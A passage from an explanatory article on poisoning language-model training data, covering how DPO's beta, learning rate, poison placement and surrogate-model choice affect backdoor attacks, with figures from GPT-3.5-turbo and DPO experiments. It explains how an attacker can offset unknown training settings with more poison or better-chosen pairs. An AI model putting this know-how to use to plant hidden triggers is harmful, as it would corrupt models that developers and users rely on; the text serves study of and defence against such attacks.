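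The attacker also can't see DPO's β parameter, which controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. Lower values of β made the attack more effective, and more passes over the data generally did too.

Neither team varied the size of the dataset, so their results don't show whether 212 chosen pairs would be enough among a million. The results also don't cover the reinforcement learning that developers now use for coding and mathematics, where an automatic check often replaces the reward model. When it does, there are no human preferences to mislabel, so the 5% figure doesn't apply.

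### What ignorance of the recipe costs an attacker

For plain-text poison in fine-tuning, the learning rate is the attacker's most important unknown among the settings that researchers have varied. An attacker can make up for not knowing it by adding more poison. In the GPT-3.5-turbo experiment, 90 poisoned examples worked across the whole sixteenfold range of learning rates, so an attacker who did not know the rate needed at most 70 extra examples. The poison's position in the training order can matter more, because even a large amount may fail in the wrong place, but random shuffling removes most of that risk. The effect of the optimiser on plain-text poison is still unknown, though the attacker can probably assume that the developer will use Adam or something similar.

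Optimised poison depends on more details of the training recipe than other poison does, and adding more poison doesn't always make the attack more successful. Data augmentation, or a model architecture the attacker hadn't expected, ruined several of the attacks on image models, including some that had succeeded about 90% of the time.

In the DPO experiments, a well-informed attacker needed one-eighth as much poison as one who picked pairs at random. Both used the same trigger and swapped labels in the same way, so the difference came from the choice of pairs. To make that choice, the attacker needed the clean data and a suitable surrogate model. When Pathmanathan and colleagues compared the best 0.5% of pairs for three models, the lists for Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B overlapped by 22%, and the list for Llama 2 7B had almost nothing in common with either. They did not test whether pairs chosen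 with one model would poison another, but an attacker with the wrong surrogate might do little better than picking at random.
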